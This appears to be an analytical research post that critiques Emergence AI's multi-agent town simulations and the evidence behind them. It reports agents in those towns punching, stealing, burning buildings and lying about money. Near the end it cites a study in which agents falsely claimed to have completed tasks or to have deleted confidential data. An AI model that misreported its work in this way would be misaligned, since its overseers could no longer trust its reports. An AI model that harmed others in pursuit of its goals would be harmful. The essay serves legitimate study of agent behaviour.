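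In the Grok town, violence began within hours. The published log shows that Blackbox punched Anchor at 18:25 on the first day and Anchor punched back within the same minute. Just over an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) counts more than 100 assaults and six fires over the town's whole run. None of the published accounts dates the fire at the police station.

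The classifier's daily totals give a rough idea of what happened later, though they overstate crime because they include failed attempts and agents' mentions of earlier acts. In the Grok town, the classifier flagged 51 violations on the first day, then 93, 100, 71, 84 and 15 over the next five days. The total did not jump and stay high after the second day, regardless of which day the police station burned, but violations per agent may have risen as the population shrank.

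The mixed town has a clearer timeline, but it relies on a weak source, Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investment newsletter that misstates the number of agents per model. It reports that a change in economic policy left three agents dead on Day 4, and that on Day 5 Flora burned the town hall and the library and Mira set fire to the police station. Akkil and colleagues say that Flora burned three buildings on Day 4, so the arson may have started a day earlier.

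If March 29 was Day 1, the fires at the town hall and police station were on April 2. The next table shows the average number of violations the classifier flagged per day.

| Dates | Flagged violations per day |
|---|---|
| March 29 to April 1 | 12 |
| April 2 | 23 |
| April 3 to 7 | 36 |
| April 8 | 162 |
| April 9 to 12 | 47 |
| April 13 to 14 | 1.5 |

The classifier's records cover 17 dates for a 15-day experiment, so the fires may have happened a day or two later. Either way, the classifier had flagged at least 47 violations before the day of the fires. Crime came first in both towns, and the fires were themselves crimes. This order better fits the explanation that misbehavior damages institutions than the explanation that collapse starts the misbehavior.

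The fires could still have made matters worse. Flagged violations tripled between the first four days and the five days after April 2. But they were already increasing, three agents had just died, and agents' talk about the fires would also have raised the count. Each fire closed a building for only four of the experiment's 360 hours. The police station hadn't been punishing anyone automatically, so criminals had little more to gain after it burned.

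Self-government continued after the town hall fire. The mixed town added 15 articles to its constitution over the whole run, and near the end its agents voted to remove Mira, which was the most severe sanction available. Mira cast the deciding vote and described it in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence."

The agents passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, and the surviving agents spent several days preparing to welcome Lux, who never appeared.

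### Two totals for the mixed town

The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the violations in the paper's table by agent add up to only 237 (158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 fires). Akkil and colleagues don't explain the other 115.

Different definitions could explain some of the gap, since the paper counts punches, thefts and fires, while the project summary's definition of crime also mentions intimidation. But the table seems to include intimidation too, because the only act of violence it attributes to Kade was a threat.

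The table may instead cover only part of the run. It lists 28 fires by Flora, but an appendix to the same paper lists 56, including 12 on Day 12. On Day 10, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings. If the table stops soon after that, its total for Flora is about right for that date. Adding the 28 missing fires brings the overall total to 265, and later crimes by Flora and others could account for the remaining 87. This is a guess that could be checked against the full action logs. The paper says it releases the logs, but in June 2026 the project summary still described the data on individual actions as "coming soon." In September, Emergence AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no public datasets.

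The paper's claims about particular agents rest on the smaller total, including its claim that Flora and Mira committed 91% of the violations. If the table leaves out the last few days, that share and each model's violation rate could change.

### The same models among different neighbors

The mixed town is a rough test of whether an agent's behavior depends on the other agents in the town. The table shows violations as a percentage of actions.

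| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Grok agents' violation rate fell by about 90%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them. Most of the town's agents did commit few violations, but the paper elsewhere says a "high-violation majority" surrounded the Claude agents.

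The drop could also be explained by which model played which character. Blackbox, Anchor and Flora started the fighting in the Grok town. In the mixed town, Gemini played Anchor and Flora, while Grok still played Blackbox, which committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, so a few calmer agents could have prevented many later punches without changing what any agent considered acceptable. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the mixed town many times and assigning models to characters at random.

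Neither the model nor the character alone fully explains how an agent behaved. Among the agents Gemini played in the mixed town, Flora and Mira each committed more than 100 violations, while Anchor committed three. Kade broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when Grok played it in the Grok town, and in 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town.

According to the blog post, the Claude agents show that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three acts by one of them, Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice on Day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none. Controlled experiments have shown that peers can influence agents, but Kade's acts look more like revenge than imitation. There was no tribunal to punish Flora, so Kade had few other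 ways to respond.

The Claude agents committed only three violations while others burned the town hall and robbed their neighbors without an automatic penalty, which is fairly good evidence that the Claude agents had internalized the rules. They also told none of the verified lies in the mixed town, although agents running the same model had repeatedly lied about money in the Claude town. Whatever kept them from committing crimes doesn't seem to have made them as consistently honest.

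According to the blog post, crime in the mixed town leveled off at 352 when seven agents had died. The deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the agents may have developed some restraint. Flora and Mira committed most of the recorded crimes, and both were dead by the end, which would have cut crime even if nobody else changed.

### How far the towns can be trusted

All these figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. This makes it less likely that the Grok town died out by chance, but they don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied. They also say they aren't making causal claims about the models.

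The company also used cheaper versions of the models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and the version of Grok it used did not reason before answering. It has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4. Stronger models might stay alive more reliably, which would make it easier to separate crime from starvation.

More importantly for the question of collapse, the researchers didn't remove an institution from any town. The platform can simulate a sudden shortage or the failure of shared infrastructure, but this study didn't use those features. The agents decided when to burn the police station, so the fire can't be treated as an experiment on what happens when a town loses its police.

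An outside critic, the blogger at alphai.cz (2026), warns that the results depend heavily on the tools and the world the developers built. The caution is reasonable, because agents in Emergence World could gain influence by punching each other, and their prompts urged them to act rather than talk. A world without those incentives might have had far less crime. But the four single-model towns all shared this design, so it can't explain the differences between them.

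Two of the company's own interpretations also call for caution. The Grok agents were fighting within hours, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Crimes in the Gemini town rose steadily for the whole 15 days, although the blog post says that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually.

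### Agents on a network of their own

Agents have also met outside simulations. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets agents post and comment while people are supposed only to watch. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), Manik and Wang studied about 39,000 posts by some 14,000 agents. Using a list of words, they classified about 18% of the posts as encouraging other agents to take an action. These posts were more likely than others to attract replies warning against risky behavior.

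The replies suggest that agents can enforce norms without anyone assigning them the job. But a warning carries no penalty, and the study doesn't show whether agents behaved differently after receiving one. Word lists also can't reliably distinguish a dangerous instruction from harmless advice. Manik and Wang did not compare periods with and without working moderation, so their results don't show what happens when an institution fails.

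It is also unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook came from independent agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether a supposed agent was a person using a script. One owner could therefore make a norm look widespread.

Agents' reports about themselves are not reliable enough to replace records of what they did. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents with real tools can fail, found that agents often claimed to have completed tasks they had not. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Emergence World's researchers could check an agent's claim of poverty against its credit balance. On an open network, the records needed for this kind of check may be spread across thousands of owners' computers.
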